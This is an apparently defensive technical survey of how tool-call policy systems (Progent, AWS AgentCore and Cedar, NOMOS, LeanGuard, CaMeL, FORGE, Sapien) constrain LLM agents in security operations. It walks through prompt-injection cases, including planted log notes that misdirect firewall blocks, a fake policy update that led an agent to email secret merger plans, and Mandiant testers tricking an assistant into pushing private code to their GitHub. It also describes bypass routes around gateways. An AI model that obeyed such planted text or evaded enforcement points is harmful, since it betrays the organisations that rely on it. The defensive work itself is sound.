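A developer has two ways to keep an agent from using a tool. The developer can leave the tool out of the list the model receives, so the model has no description of it, or include the tool and refuse any call to it.

AgentDojo includes a defence in which an LLM picks the tools a task needs before the agent starts work, and the software hides the others from the model. Shi and colleagues found that this stopped fewer attacks than Progent and interfered more with legitimate tasks. Hiding works on whole tools, so it either removes a tool the agent needs or leaves it available with any parameter values. The five-tool agent needs to isolate workstations, and hiding the isolation tool to protect the payroll server would prevent that.

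Hiding tools that an agent never needs saves space in the model's context and keeps the model from wasting steps on calls that the software would refuse. The model may also be less likely to make plans that depend on a tool it has never seen.

However, hiding a tool changes only what the model reads. Planted text could name the hidden tool, and the model might then write a call to it. If the software behind the agent accepts that call, the tool still works. The enforcement point should therefore refuse calls to any tool that is not on the list. It is safer still to leave the tool out of the software and give the agent no password or key that would let it do the same thing another way. The shell in the five-tool example is excluded in both ways.

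Refused calls also leave useful evidence. A triage agent that unexpectedly tries to isolate the payroll server has probably read planted text or is malfunctioning, and the SOC should find out why in either case. If the engineers had hidden the isolation tool, the same planted text might have produced no call and therefore no record. A refused call merits its own alert, sent to a person or to software that doesn't rely on the same agent.

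Progent can block only the tool calls that reach it. A developer can build it into an agent's code, or a user can run it as a proxy that passes messages between the agent and its tools. The proxy needs no changes to the agent, so it suits commercial products whose code the customer can't edit. But Shi and colleagues warn that it can't protect tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools never pass through it. A SOC that buys a triage agent and puts a proxy in front of its SIEM and firewall should ask the vendor whether the agent has a built-in shell or web browser.

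## Amazon's policy gateway and how tool rules are written

A SOC can already buy a service that enforces the same kind of rule as Progent, which is a research system. The service, called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, is part of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for building and running agents. It checks tool calls at a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, using rules written in Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language. The SOC still needs rules that match what it wants, and several systems now use a language model to draft them.

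### One call through the gateway

Suppose a triage agent reads a log entry that lists a range of internet addresses as the source of an attack, and decides to block that range. The SOC has connected its firewall to an AgentCore gateway, so the agent sends the request to the gateway.

The request has to identify the caller, and AWS's *Schema constraints* describes two ways to do this. With OAuth, a widely used login standard, the request carries a token that contains the caller's ID and labels such as a username or role. With IAM, Amazon's system of accounts and permissions, the gateway receives only the account's identifier. The caller may be an analyst using the agent, or the agent's own account if it works alone. In both cases, the identity information shows whose agent made the call, but not what prompted it.

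The gateway also needs a list of the available tools and their parameters. AgentCore generates this list, called a schema, from the descriptions of the connected tools. Each tool becomes an action that a rule can name, and a rule's conditions can test the values in the call. The following rule, adapted from a refund example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, would cover the firewall request. The gateway identifier is shortened.

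```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Firewall___block_range",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"soc-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "triage-agent" &&
  context.input.prefix >= 24
};
```

The part in parentheses names the type of caller, the tool and the gateway. The condition requires the username "triage-agent" and a prefix length of at least 24, so each block covers at most 256 addresses if the tool accepts only IPv4.

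Cedar evaluates every rule that applies to the call. It refuses the call if any forbid rule matches, even if permit rules also match. It allows the call if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. If no rule matches, it refuses the call. A gateway whose policy engine contains no rules therefore refuses every call, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. The order of the rules makes no difference, and no rule can refer to another.

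AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends using forbid rules for restrictions that must still apply if a broader permit rule is added later. The protected-server rule in the five-tool example is one such restriction.

If Cedar allows the call, the gateway passes it to the firewall. Otherwise the firewall never receives it, and the agent gets a refusal. AWS logs the decision either way.

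A refusal can also include the reason for it. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes another AWS product, a sandbox for agents. When it blocks an action, the sandbox returns an error that names the rule. In AWS's example, an incident-response agent that has posted too many Slack messages learns from the error that it should wait.

### Where models enter the decision

AWS made the policy service generally available in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers now write its rules in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that also lets rules depend on earlier calls. Existing Cedar rules work without changes.

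Since June, rules have also been able to use results from Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's set of detectors for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) lists five regions with this feature. The detectors can examine the values sent to a tool and the tool's output. This closes a gap Shah found in April, when the Bedrock guardrail in his test did not inspect tool results. The announcement gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show whether the detectors would recognise commands disguised as operations notes.

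A rule with a guardrail condition depends on a detector's score as well as on fixed facts. Cedar still handles the same score the same way every time, but the detector produces that score from text an attacker may have written. A SOC should add guardrail conditions to its fixed limits rather than replace the limits with them. If the detector then misses an injection, the limit of 256 blocked addresses per call still applies.

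Microsoft's toolkit, by contrast, keeps models out of this step. *ADR 0004* (2026), the decision record dated 26 March, requires declarative rules or a policy language such as Cedar or Rego. It cites speed and reproducibility, and adds that a check that calls a model stops working when the model service is unavailable, which matters during an incident. Fixed rules can't interpret nuance, so Microsoft relies partly on people to review a "shadow mode" trial, in which the software records what it would have refused without blocking anything. AgentCore has a similar log-only mode, which AWS's *Temporal policies* suggests using before enforcement.

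### Tools the agent can reach another way

AWS says its enforcement covers all tool traffic routed through the gateway. As with Progent's proxy, the rules don't apply to calls that take another route. If the triage agent has a command shell and can read the firewall's password from a file, it can change the firewall directly, and an engineer who checked only the gateway's log would find no violation.

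The SOC can prevent this by giving the firewall's password only to the gateway and blocking other network routes to the firewall. Strands Box, which AWS released as a developer preview in October 2026, automates much of this work. The operating system confines the agent, and the agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic must all pass through checkpoints that enforce the rules. For configured services, the agent holds a placeholder instead of the real key, and the sandbox inserts the key as the request leaves. If an attacker got the agent to print all its stored keys, the output would contain only placeholders.

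The sandbox's rules also don't cover what the agent does with a file if a developer gives it direct access to that file. Marc Brooker of AWS told Help Net Security that the design requires trusting more code, including complex interpreters, and that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy. The preview runs only on recent Macs, with Linux support still to come.

Another option is to check each action on the machine it affects. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes Rex, a tool that does this for scripts. An agent writes a script in a small language with no direct access to the operating system, and Rex checks every file, network and process operation against a Cedar policy before carrying it out. A repair agent could read logs and restart one service without being able to delete anything. Rex doesn't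 restrict what an agent does if it logs in to the same machine by ordinary means.

The systems behind the gateway can also enforce the permissions of the person using the agent. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) gives AWS's example of an agent that serves both sales and finance staff. When a salesperson uses the agent, the database refuses to give it any finance records. This second barrier is useful but weaker in a SOC, because a senior analyst may have permission to isolate any computer in the company, and an agent that inherits her permissions could do the same.

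### What 48 blocked attacks show

Such checks add little delay. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) tested software that intercepts tool calls before they run. It extracts all the text from a call's parameters, searches it for 22 patterns typical of known attacks and then applies the customer's own rules. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds on a local installation, whereas a model often takes several seconds to respond.

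The software blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly refused 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. Yuan and colleagues selected the attacks from documented techniques, mostly SQL injection, prompt injection, harmful shell commands and attempts to reach forbidden files. The 22 patterns are designed to detect the same techniques, so the test provides little evidence of how well they would block new kinds of attack. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could still be about 6%.

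The false refusals could be more frequent in a SOC than the reported 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries with "or" in their conditions, which resembles a common form of SQL injection. An agent investigating SQL injection has to search the logs for the attacker's text, so its harmless calls would contain real attack strings. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools, and a log-search tool would probably need one. The software also can't stop a tool call made outside the libraries it monitors, a limit stated in its threat model.

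### Drafting rules from plain language

Cedar's syntax takes time to learn, so AWS lets customers describe a rule in English and have a model translate it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the service generates candidate rules and checks them against the schema. A rule that named a nonexistent tool would fail this check. The service then uses automated reasoning, which works out mathematically what a rule allows without trying every possible call. This step looks for rules that are too broad or too narrow and for conditions that nothing can satisfy. For example, a rule that required a prefix of at least 24 and below 16 could never allow a call.

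These checks catch many slips, but they cannot compare a rule with what the engineer intended. If the engineer typed 14 instead of 24, the rule would let the agent block 262,144 addresses at once. It would still be sensible in form, since it would allow some calls and refuse others.

AWS also advises customers to avoid vague wording, for example by replacing a "reasonable" amount with a number and adding brackets to "A or B and C" to show which conditions belong together. Much of a SOC's written guidance is harder to turn into precise rules. A procedure might require analysts to isolate a machine when there is strong evidence of compromise, but the call to the isolation tool has no parameter for the strength of the evidence. Engineers could require approval or restrict which machines can be isolated, but neither rule would fully match the procedure.

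In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts rules from larger collections of material. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a model can read procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning flags conflicting rules, and the customer can see which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked. Greenlight can later suggest updates based on the agent's recent activity.

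That last feature needs care in a SOC because a security agent's records may contain attackers' text and calls that such text caused. The model could treat those calls as normal work and propose a rule that permits them. Greenlight requires a person's approval, and that person should check which recorded calls led to each new permission.

Rules about earlier calls are also harder to check mathematically. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools can't handle the conditions Dogwood added for writing these rules.

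### Three ways to divide the work

Researchers have varied how much they rely on a model to write and enforce tool rules. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write a plan for each request and help enforce it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a model to extract rules from a company's written policy, then uses ordinary code to correct and enforce those rules. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a model only to draft a formal policy, which people correct by hand.

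| | DRIFT | NOMOS | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model writes | Planned tool calls and their parameters | Candidate rules from a policy document | First draft of a formal policy |
| Checks before use | None on the plan | Code tests whether each rule can work | People review the rules; a proof covers the checking code |
| What runs at each call | Comparison with the plan; a model judges risky departures | Fixed rules | Fixed rules |
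| Planted-text attacks that succeeded | 30.7% before, 1.4% after | 46.5% before, 0% after | 22.3% before, 3.8% after |

The attack rates come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the systems. DRIFT's rates are for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, NOMOS's are for Gemma 4 26B on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and LeanGuard's are for five Qwen models on DTap, a newer collection of attacks.

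### DRIFT: a plan for each request

DRIFT's model writes the plan before the agent reads any outside data. If a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the plan lists the tools to call, in order, and the values they should receive. Planted text that changes the destination to New York would produce a call that doesn't match the plan.

Agents often need steps the plan left out. DRIFT automatically approves an unplanned call that only reads data. If the call would change data or contact someone, a model checks whether it fits the user's request, and DRIFT asks the user if the model finds it doesn't. In the tests, Li and colleagues treated every such question as a refusal.

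Neither Progent's task policies nor a plan written before an investigation can name every computer that will need isolating. The call to isolate a computer, the most consequential one, would therefore depend on a model's judgement, which Microsoft's toolkit doesn't allow.

DRIFT also tries to counter attacks on the agent's written answer. Another model examines each tool result and masks instructions that conflict with the request, such as an order to recommend a particular hotel. This could remove some commands from a log before the agent reads it. But the false diagnoses in AIOpsDoom contain no such commands, and a SOC may need the masked text as evidence.

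### NOMOS: finding rules that can't work

Yu and colleagues took the written policies for airline and retail customer service from τ²-bench, a test of agents that serve simulated customers. Gemma 4 26B read each policy five times and proposed rules each time. It could use only conditions from a fixed list that people had prepared. The software kept the rules that appeared in most of the readings.

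Many of the proposals were unusable. Ordinary code repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for the retailer (13%). One sentence required the agent to authenticate a customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that look up a customer to authenticate them, so no conversation could have got past it. Other rules tested a parameter the tool didn't have, or required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status.

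When Yu and colleagues switched off all these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required authentication in the airline test, which has no authentication tool, so the rule would have refused every call.

Once the rules are in place, NOMOS takes about three microseconds per decision and doesn't use a model. It ignores the agent's claims and takes facts only from the user's messages and the fields in tool results. A planted note that the customer has approved a payment therefore doesn't count as approval. This protection would be weaker for a SOC, whose logs contain attacker-controlled fields. Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who alters the fields the rules use.

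They measured compliance against a separate set of hand-written rules. Among calls that changed data, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline agent made only a third as many changes with NOMOS, because the software refused so many attempts. It still completed more tasks (47.6%, versus 39.2% without it), but the difference could be due to chance because each task was attempted only once.

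AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for its banking tasks. The policy produced three rules, one of which allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or already paid. The attacker received no money in any of the 288 trials. Progent's model-written policies allowed 5.6% of attacks on the same tasks and model. Most of those attacks came in tasks such as "pay the bill, like last month", where the request didn't name a recipient, so the policy-writing model had little to restrict.

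NOMOS couldn't stop a payment to the wrong person when that person was a familiar recipient, which happened in 8 of the 288 trials. In a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B, planted text caused $41,250 in payments to recipients already in the account's history.

Strict policies such as the rule about named recipients also block some legitimate work when an agent has to discover its targets. With no attack under way, success on the banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In AgentDojo's other settings, it fell by 5 to 76 percentage points, with the largest drop where legitimate tasks involved people or items that the agent found by reading. Security agents usually find their targets this way, so a similar rule for isolating machines would prevent much of their useful work.

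### LeanGuard: proving the checker correct

LeanGuard's policies are programs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. A model drafted the policies for τ²-bench from the benchmark's text, and Sankar and colleagues corrected them, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. Like Cedar, LeanGuard refuses a call unless some rule permits it. It also refuses a call if any information a rule needs is missing or malformed.

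Sankar and colleagues defined each policy's meaning in formal logic, separately from the code that checks calls. They then proved that, for every possible policy and history of events, the code allows a call only if the definition permits it. Lean checks the proof when somebody builds the policy, so the system doesn't have to construct one at each call. A conventional test suite can't provide this assurance because it covers only the cases that somebody thought to include.

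The proof assumes, but does not guarantee, that the software receives accurate facts and that every consequential call passes through it. Even a perfect checker can make the wrong decision if an attacker controls the field that supplies its facts, and it cannot check calls that the agent sends to the firewall by another route.

In the τ²-bench tests, agents without LeanGuard carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and agents with it carried out none. The zero is expected from the proof, since the count uses the same rules that LeanGuard enforces. The effect on task completion is more informative. The success rate fell from 72.7% without LeanGuard to 68.9% when agents were told only that a refused call had not run. When they were told which rule the call violated and given a hint, the rate was 70.9%, and the remaining gap from 72.7% could be due to chance.

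On DTap, the rules allowed agents to read data but not to change anything. Attacks through planted text fell from 22.3% to 3.8%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, stayed at about 75%. In a SOC, similar rules might have little effect on an agent that only investigates but severely limit one that has to respond.

The proof doesn't cover the text of the agent's responses. In the customer-service and travel tests, attacks that did harm through that text succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it.

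Sankar and colleagues also built a search for small changes that would make a refused call acceptable. In tests on recorded refusals, 252 calls had failed because of a parameter value, and for 88 of them the search found an alternative and proved it was permitted. Such a search could help a customer who asked for a refund to the wrong card. It would be risky in a SOC, where planted text might have prompted the original call. If a security agent asked to isolate the payroll server, the nearest permitted call might isolate an uncompromised workstation instead.

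### Correct rules and intended rules

A rule can pass every formal check and still differ from what its writer wanted. In AWS's documentation, *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement as a refund limit of "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule below it accepts only amounts under $500. Following the rule as written, Cedar would always refuse a refund of exactly $500. The difference hardly matters for a refund, but the same mistake in a SOC's rule could exclude a /24 address range the agent was supposed to be able to block.

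NOMOS produced a more serious case during development. A telecom company's policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. The rule used a real tool and a valid condition, so it passed all structural checks.

Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying recorded conversations in which the unprotected agent had succeeded. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A SOC could test its own rules this way, using calls from past investigations that its analysts considered correct. Replay is much better at finding rules that refuse too much than rules that allow too much, because ordinary records may contain few of the calls an attacker would want. The SOC also needs a list of calls the rules must refuse, ideally written by someone who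 hasn't seen the rules.

People make the same errors when they write rules by hand. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows a passenger to upgrade the cabin. NOMOS's rule blocked both, and so did the corresponding rule in the hand-written set that Yu and colleagues used for comparison. Because both sets contained the mistake, comparing them could not reveal it. Yu and colleagues found it by examining refusals that a model had judged inconsistent with the full policy.

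Tests that a model writes for its own rules are weaker evidence than tests written independently by a person. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) had models turn airline policies into code that checks compliance. Their software rewrote the code until it passed tests based on model-generated examples or the attempts ran out. They then ran 61 tests that one of the researchers had written by hand. Code from the best model, GPT-4.1, passed 82% of these on average when people had matched each part of the policy to the right tool, and 75% when another model had done the matching.

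Some disagreements about what a policy means can't be settled from its text. The airline policy requires a customer's confirmation before a change, but doesn't make clear whether one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. If each change needs its own confirmation, the unprotected agent in the NOMOS tests broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes. If one confirmation is enough for the group, it broke the policy in 36.8%. Neither a proof nor an automated check can show which reading is right. A SOC faces the same problem when an analyst approves isolating "the affected workstations" and the agent then finds three more. Its managers should decide whether the approval covers the additional workstations before anyone turns the procedure into a rule.

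## Policies that track data sources and earlier calls

Mandiant testers persuaded a company's internal AI assistant to copy sensitive internal repositories to their own GitHub account, according to Help Net Security's account of a September 2026 Mandiant report. The assistant managed the company's code repositories and its build and release systems. The testers convinced it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. GitHub was on the list of approved domains, so nothing stopped the assistant from pushing the company's code there.

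The rule was too broad. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so the domain alone doesn't show who will receive the code.

### When a narrower rule is enough

A per-call rule like Progent's could have stopped the push by checking more of the address:

```
allow  push_code  when destination match "^https://github[.]com/our-company/"
```

The account name comes right after the domain in a GitHub address, so this rule allows pushes only to the company's own account. The software has to check the address that will receive the code, because Git, the program that copies code between repositories, lets users give an address a nickname such as "origin" and later point the nickname somewhere else. The company could also keep its own token at the enforcement point and give the assistant no way to use a different one.

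Such a rule works as long as each destination is always or never acceptable. Suppose the company also publishes a free software library through an account it shares with a partner. The assistant may push the library there, but not the payroll code. A rule could list which repository may go to which account, but the assistant might first copy the payroll code into the library's folder. The push would then have the same parameters as a legitimate one. To refuse it, the software needs provenance, a record of which sources the files came from.

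### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot change

One way to get reliable provenance is to keep outside data away from the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes CaMeL as separating control from data by planning first and executing afterwards.

Suppose an analyst asks an agent of this kind to block the address behind alert 4127. The work would go as follows:

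1. A planning model reads the analyst's request and no outside data. It writes a short program that fetches the alert, extracts the address and blocks it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. To extract the address, it gives the alert's text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter records that the value came from the alert, and keeps this record with the value wherever the program uses it.
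4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their sources against a policy.

Text planted in the alert reaches only the second model. It can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished before the interpreter fetched the alert. This guarantee holds however persuasive the text is, but it covers only the choice of steps. The planted text could still make the second model return the payroll server's address, and the program would then try to block that address. The policy can refuse this call if it includes a suitable rule about data sources. If the program uses the second model to write a summary, the design doesn't ensure that the summary is true.

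The plan is also rigid. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL's policies are fixed in structure and suit only single-turn tasks that the plan itself can carry out. An investigator who finds a stolen password on one computer will want to check where else it was used, but the plan would include that check only if the planning model had foreseen it.

### FORGE: rules over a record of events

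Palumbo and colleagues built a system called FORGE that records what an agent does without changing the agent's design. Each message, tool call and tool result becomes an event in a graph, with an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. A tool result gets an arrow from the call that produced it. A model's message gets an arrow from every message in its context, because nobody can tell which of them the model used. FORGE deliberately errs toward too many arrows, which can cause unnecessary refusals, because a missing arrow can hide an attacker's influence.

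People write the rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases, or have a model translate them from plain language and then check the result. This policy from the paper stops an agent from sending secrets to outsiders after it has read untrusted text:

```
Tainted(e)    :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)    :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e)  :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e)  :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
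Deny(a)       :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and commas mean "and". The first two lines mark an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. The second line can apply to its own results, so taint spreads along a chain of any length. The next two lines do the same for secrets, and the last line blocks any action that has both labels and sends data outside.

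Palumbo and colleagues tested this policy on an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small 2025 model, that could read files and send email. A planted document made to look like a policy update told the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outside "auditor", supposedly with the security chief's approval. When the only safeguard was a prompt against leaking data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With the policy, the agent tried to email an outsider six times across five trials, and FORGE blocked all six attempts. The agent also completed its legitimate task in each of those trials.

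Five trials are too few to show how often the model would fall for such a claim. The refusals are better evidence because they follow from the rule and don't depend on the model. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies will never run, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and keeps an accurate record of events. If an agent's code opened a raw network connection, FORGE would not intercept it. The guarantee also doesn't help if the policy is wrong.

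Mandiant's test shows how that could happen. The push sent private code outside, but the policy above would refuse it only if the software also classed the testers' messages as untrusted input. If the software treated them as trusted employees, the taint condition would not be met and the push would go ahead. Without that condition, the policy would block every outside transfer of secrets, which is probably the right choice for source code.

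FORGE can also enforce rules about the order of calls. In a test with VS Code Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, FORGE blocked the assistant from pushing code until security scanners had passed every recent edit. The graph has to show that the scan came after the edit and covered it. In one example, the assistant wrote a search feature that was open to SQL injection. FORGE blocked the push, a scanner then found the flaw, and the assistant fixed it.

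This rule governs pushes, but it would probably not have stopped Mandiant's testers. Their assistant copied existing repositories, so there may have been no recent edits to scan, and the rule doesn't check where a push goes.

### One tainted value or a tainted context

Taint spreads too easily for much security work. Once a security agent reads one log line written by a stranger, all its later actions depend on that line. One policy in FIDES, an earlier research system, blocks any consequential action once the context contains untrusted text. Under that policy, a SOC agent could not isolate a machine after reading about an attack on it.

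Palumbo and colleagues wrote a second policy that checks where each value in a tool call came from. An agent that has read hostile text may still send an email if the address appears in the user's request or another trusted source. For an action such as a deletion, the user must have asked for that kind of effect, and the target must come from the request or from records the operator maintains.

They compared the two policies on AgentDojo, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The table gives the results, in per cent, for agents that also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

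| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1 | 83.7 |
| Plus a list of tools that an LLM chose | 3.1 | 73.4 |
| Plus FORGE, FIDES policy | 0.6 | 33.2 |
| Plus FORGE, policy on each value | 0.9 | 62.5 |

The two FORGE policies stopped about the same share of attacks, but agents completed nearly twice as many tasks when the policy examined each value. They still completed far fewer than with the repeated request alone. AgentDojo counts some attacks in the table as successes even though FORGE refused the calls. Without those, the attack success rate under the policy that examined each value was 0.2%, and the remaining attacks worked through the agent's final answer, which FORGE did not check.

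The attack used a standard text from the benchmark that wasn't adapted to the defence. Palumbo and colleagues also wrote the policy themselves, knowing which tools and kinds of task it had to cover. A SOC that wrote its own policy would need to test it on past cases.

Writing a policy that tracks data sources takes care. A rule that every destination must come from a trusted source allows a call with no destination, so Palumbo and colleagues added a rule that refuses such calls. They also had to handle requests that describe a target without naming it, such as "delete the largest file". FORGE works out the target from the list of files and compares it with the agent's choice. But if the agent lists the files again after the deletion, the second-largest file is now the largest, and a check against the new list would allow the agent to delete it too. A search that returns only the attacker's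 chosen file would also make that file the largest in the list. FORGE therefore refuses the deletion if the largest file in any list the agent has seen is different from the one it chose.

A SOC would find this harder. An analyst might ask an agent to isolate the machine with the most failed logins, which code can count. But an attacker can cause failed logins on any machine they can reach, so even a correct count may let them choose which machine the agent isolates.

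### Searching for an address and blocking it

The idea of checking each value's source suits a common decision in a SOC. Addresses in attacker-written text can be useful clues, and an agent should be free to search for them. It should not block one that appears only in an attacker-controlled field until a second source confirms it. The following rules, which are an illustration and untested, express this under default deny:

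```
Allow(a)      :- SearchLogs(a).
Allow(a)      :- BlockAddress(a, v), Confirmed(v).
Confirmed(v)  :- FirewallAlert(r), SourceAddress(r, v).
Confirmed(v)  :- AnalystRequest(q), Names(q, v).
```

The last two lines accept an address v if the firewall raised an alert about traffic from it or an analyst named it in a request. The firewall takes the source address from the connection, not from anything the visitor wrote.

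Suppose an attacker sends a request from 203.0.113.50 to an online shop. The request's user agent field contains a note, apparently from SOC staff, that gives the true source of the attack as 198.51.100.7. That address belongs to the shop's card payment processor.

The agent first issues a call to search the logs for 198.51.100.7. The first rule allows any search, so the software runs it. The results include the attacker's request and some routine connections from the payment company.

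Misled by the note, the agent then asks to block 198.51.100.7. The software looks for a firewall alert with that source address and finds only ordinary traffic. No analyst has named the address either, so it is unconfirmed and no rule allows the call. The software refuses the call and notifies an analyst, and the shop can still take payments. If the firewall raised an alert about the attacker's request, the agent may block 203.0.113.50.

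A looser policy that accepted any address appearing in a trusted field would have failed here, because the payment company's routine connections would have confirmed 198.51.100.7. A trusted field can show that traffic came from an address, but not that the traffic was an attack.

The rules name the sources that count as confirmation instead of listing the fields to distrust. With a list of distrusted fields, any field the engineers forgot would be trusted, just as AIOpsShield trusts records that match none of its templates. The software should also convert addresses to a standard form before comparing them, because analysts often put brackets around the dots to prevent accidental clicks, and a model may do the same.

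The fourth line has a less obvious weakness. If the agent's summary describes 198.51.100.7 as the source and an analyst responds by typing "block 198.51.100.7", the attacker's text has become a trusted request. The software could reduce this risk by showing where the address came from before accepting the request. The SOC also needs a rule against ever blocking the payment company, just as it needs one for the company's own gateway, in case an attacker sends traffic through the payment company's network.

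### Text that passes between agents

A SOC may have one agent that reads alerts and another that responds to them. The second might receive the message "block 198.51.100.7" without seeing the log entry. If the policy trusted messages from other agents, it would then trust the attacker's address. FORGE keeps one graph for all the agents, so its rules can trace the address from the block request back through the message to the User-Agent field where it started.

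Palumbo and colleagues tested rules that apply across agents on MALADE, a system of five agents running on GPT-4.1 that looks for drug side effects. An agent had to get approval before it requested drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration, and each approval covered only one agent in one session. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents accessed the labels 40 times without approval. In another 15 trials, FORGE blocked all 40 attempts to do so. The agents answered every question correctly in both conditions, and the average trial took 67.3 seconds with FORGE, compared with 59.4 seconds without it.

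This test had no attacker, and the approvals were a formality because FORGE responded to a refusal by telling the agent to keep asking until it got approval. The test therefore shows only that FORGE can enforce an order of steps and keep approvals separate. Both would be useful in a SOC, where permission to isolate a machine in one case should not carry over to the next.

The checks are fast, with a median decision time of less than a millisecond in tests of airline customer service. An agent can still finish its work after a refusal. With FORGE, the average success rate of three models on those tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, and most of the gain came from tasks where FORGE had refused something and explained why. However, the airline's rules partly define success in that benchmark, so a refusal also steers the agent towards the right answer, and there is no such rulebook for deciding whether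 a login was an attack.

### When the next step depends on what the agent finds

Pasquini and colleagues, who built AIOpsDoom, doubted that policies based on expected behaviour suit open-ended investigations. Their objection is stronger against a plan written in advance, such as CaMeL's, than against the address rules above, which let the agent follow any evidence it finds and restrict only what it blocks.

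A similar rule would probably have stopped one of the three harmful repairs in AIOpsDoom. The address of the malicious software source appeared only in text that an outsider had planted, so nothing would have confirmed it. The other two repairs are harder to stop this way, because an older version of a service will usually appear in the company's own release records, and a weaker security setting may be an ordinary value such as "off". Knowing where such a value came from doesn't show whether the repair is needed.

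Rules fixed in advance also can't grant a permission that only one case requires. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this limit in FORGE, which doesn't adapt its policy to each request. Tiffany and colleagues, mainly at Google, developed Sapien, which adapts its policy to each request. As with Progent's task policies, a model writes the rules before the agent reads any outside data, but Sapien's rules describe whole sequences of calls. Sapien allows a new call only if adding it to the earlier calls forms the beginning of a permitted sequence.

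For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy might require the agent to read the list of invoices and then make one payment to Acme for an amount on the list. Sapien would refuse a payment made before the agent had read the list, sent to another company, or for an amount not on the list. Progent can't check the amount against the list because it uses fixed values. In the refund dispute that Zhang and colleagues tested, a Sapien policy could have required the refund to equal the amount in the order record.

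The same calls can fit a policy in more than one way. If an agent has to forward an invoice and answer Bob's email, its first search of the inbox could belong to either task. Sapien keeps both interpretations until a later call rules one out, and refuses a call only if no remaining interpretation permits it. The agent can therefore do the two tasks in any order.

### Placeholders filled during the task

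When later steps are not yet known, Sapien leaves placeholders for them in the policy. If a user asks an agent to do the tasks on an online to-do list, the first policy permits only fetching the list and has a placeholder for the rest. Once the agent has the list, the policy-writing model reads it and writes rules for its tasks, and Sapien replaces the placeholder with those rules. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this respects the user's wishes because the user has given the list the same authority as the request.

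An analyst might similarly ask an agent to investigate alert 4127 and contain the affected machine. The first policy would permit fetching the alert. If the alert identifies WS-101, the next set of rules might permit collecting that machine's scheduled tasks and isolating it. Nobody would have to predict the machine or the kind of evidence involved, so placeholders address much of the objection.

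But the analyst hasn't asked the agent to follow instructions in the alert, as a user might with a to-do list. If the alert's username field contains a note that blames WS-214, the policy-writing model will read the note and may write a rule that permits isolating WS-214. To account for this risk, Tiffany and colleagues assumed in their security tests that any placeholder filled from attacker-controlled data would permit every tool call.

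As with Progent, a SOC could give the policy-writing model only facts that an attacker can't edit. In Sapien, a short function in ordinary code prepares the model's instructions for each placeholder. A model writes this function too, so the SOC's engineers would need to write or check it themselves. Rules written this way would be safer but would fit the evidence less closely.

Placeholders also help only where the policy-writing model expected to need one. Tiffany and colleagues warn that a task can fail when an obstacle, such as a broken tool, requires a workaround the model did not foresee. Their prototype fills each placeholder at most once, so an investigation that moves from machine to machine would presumably need a new placeholder in each set of rules. Filling one took 74 to 196 seconds in the tests, depending on the model.

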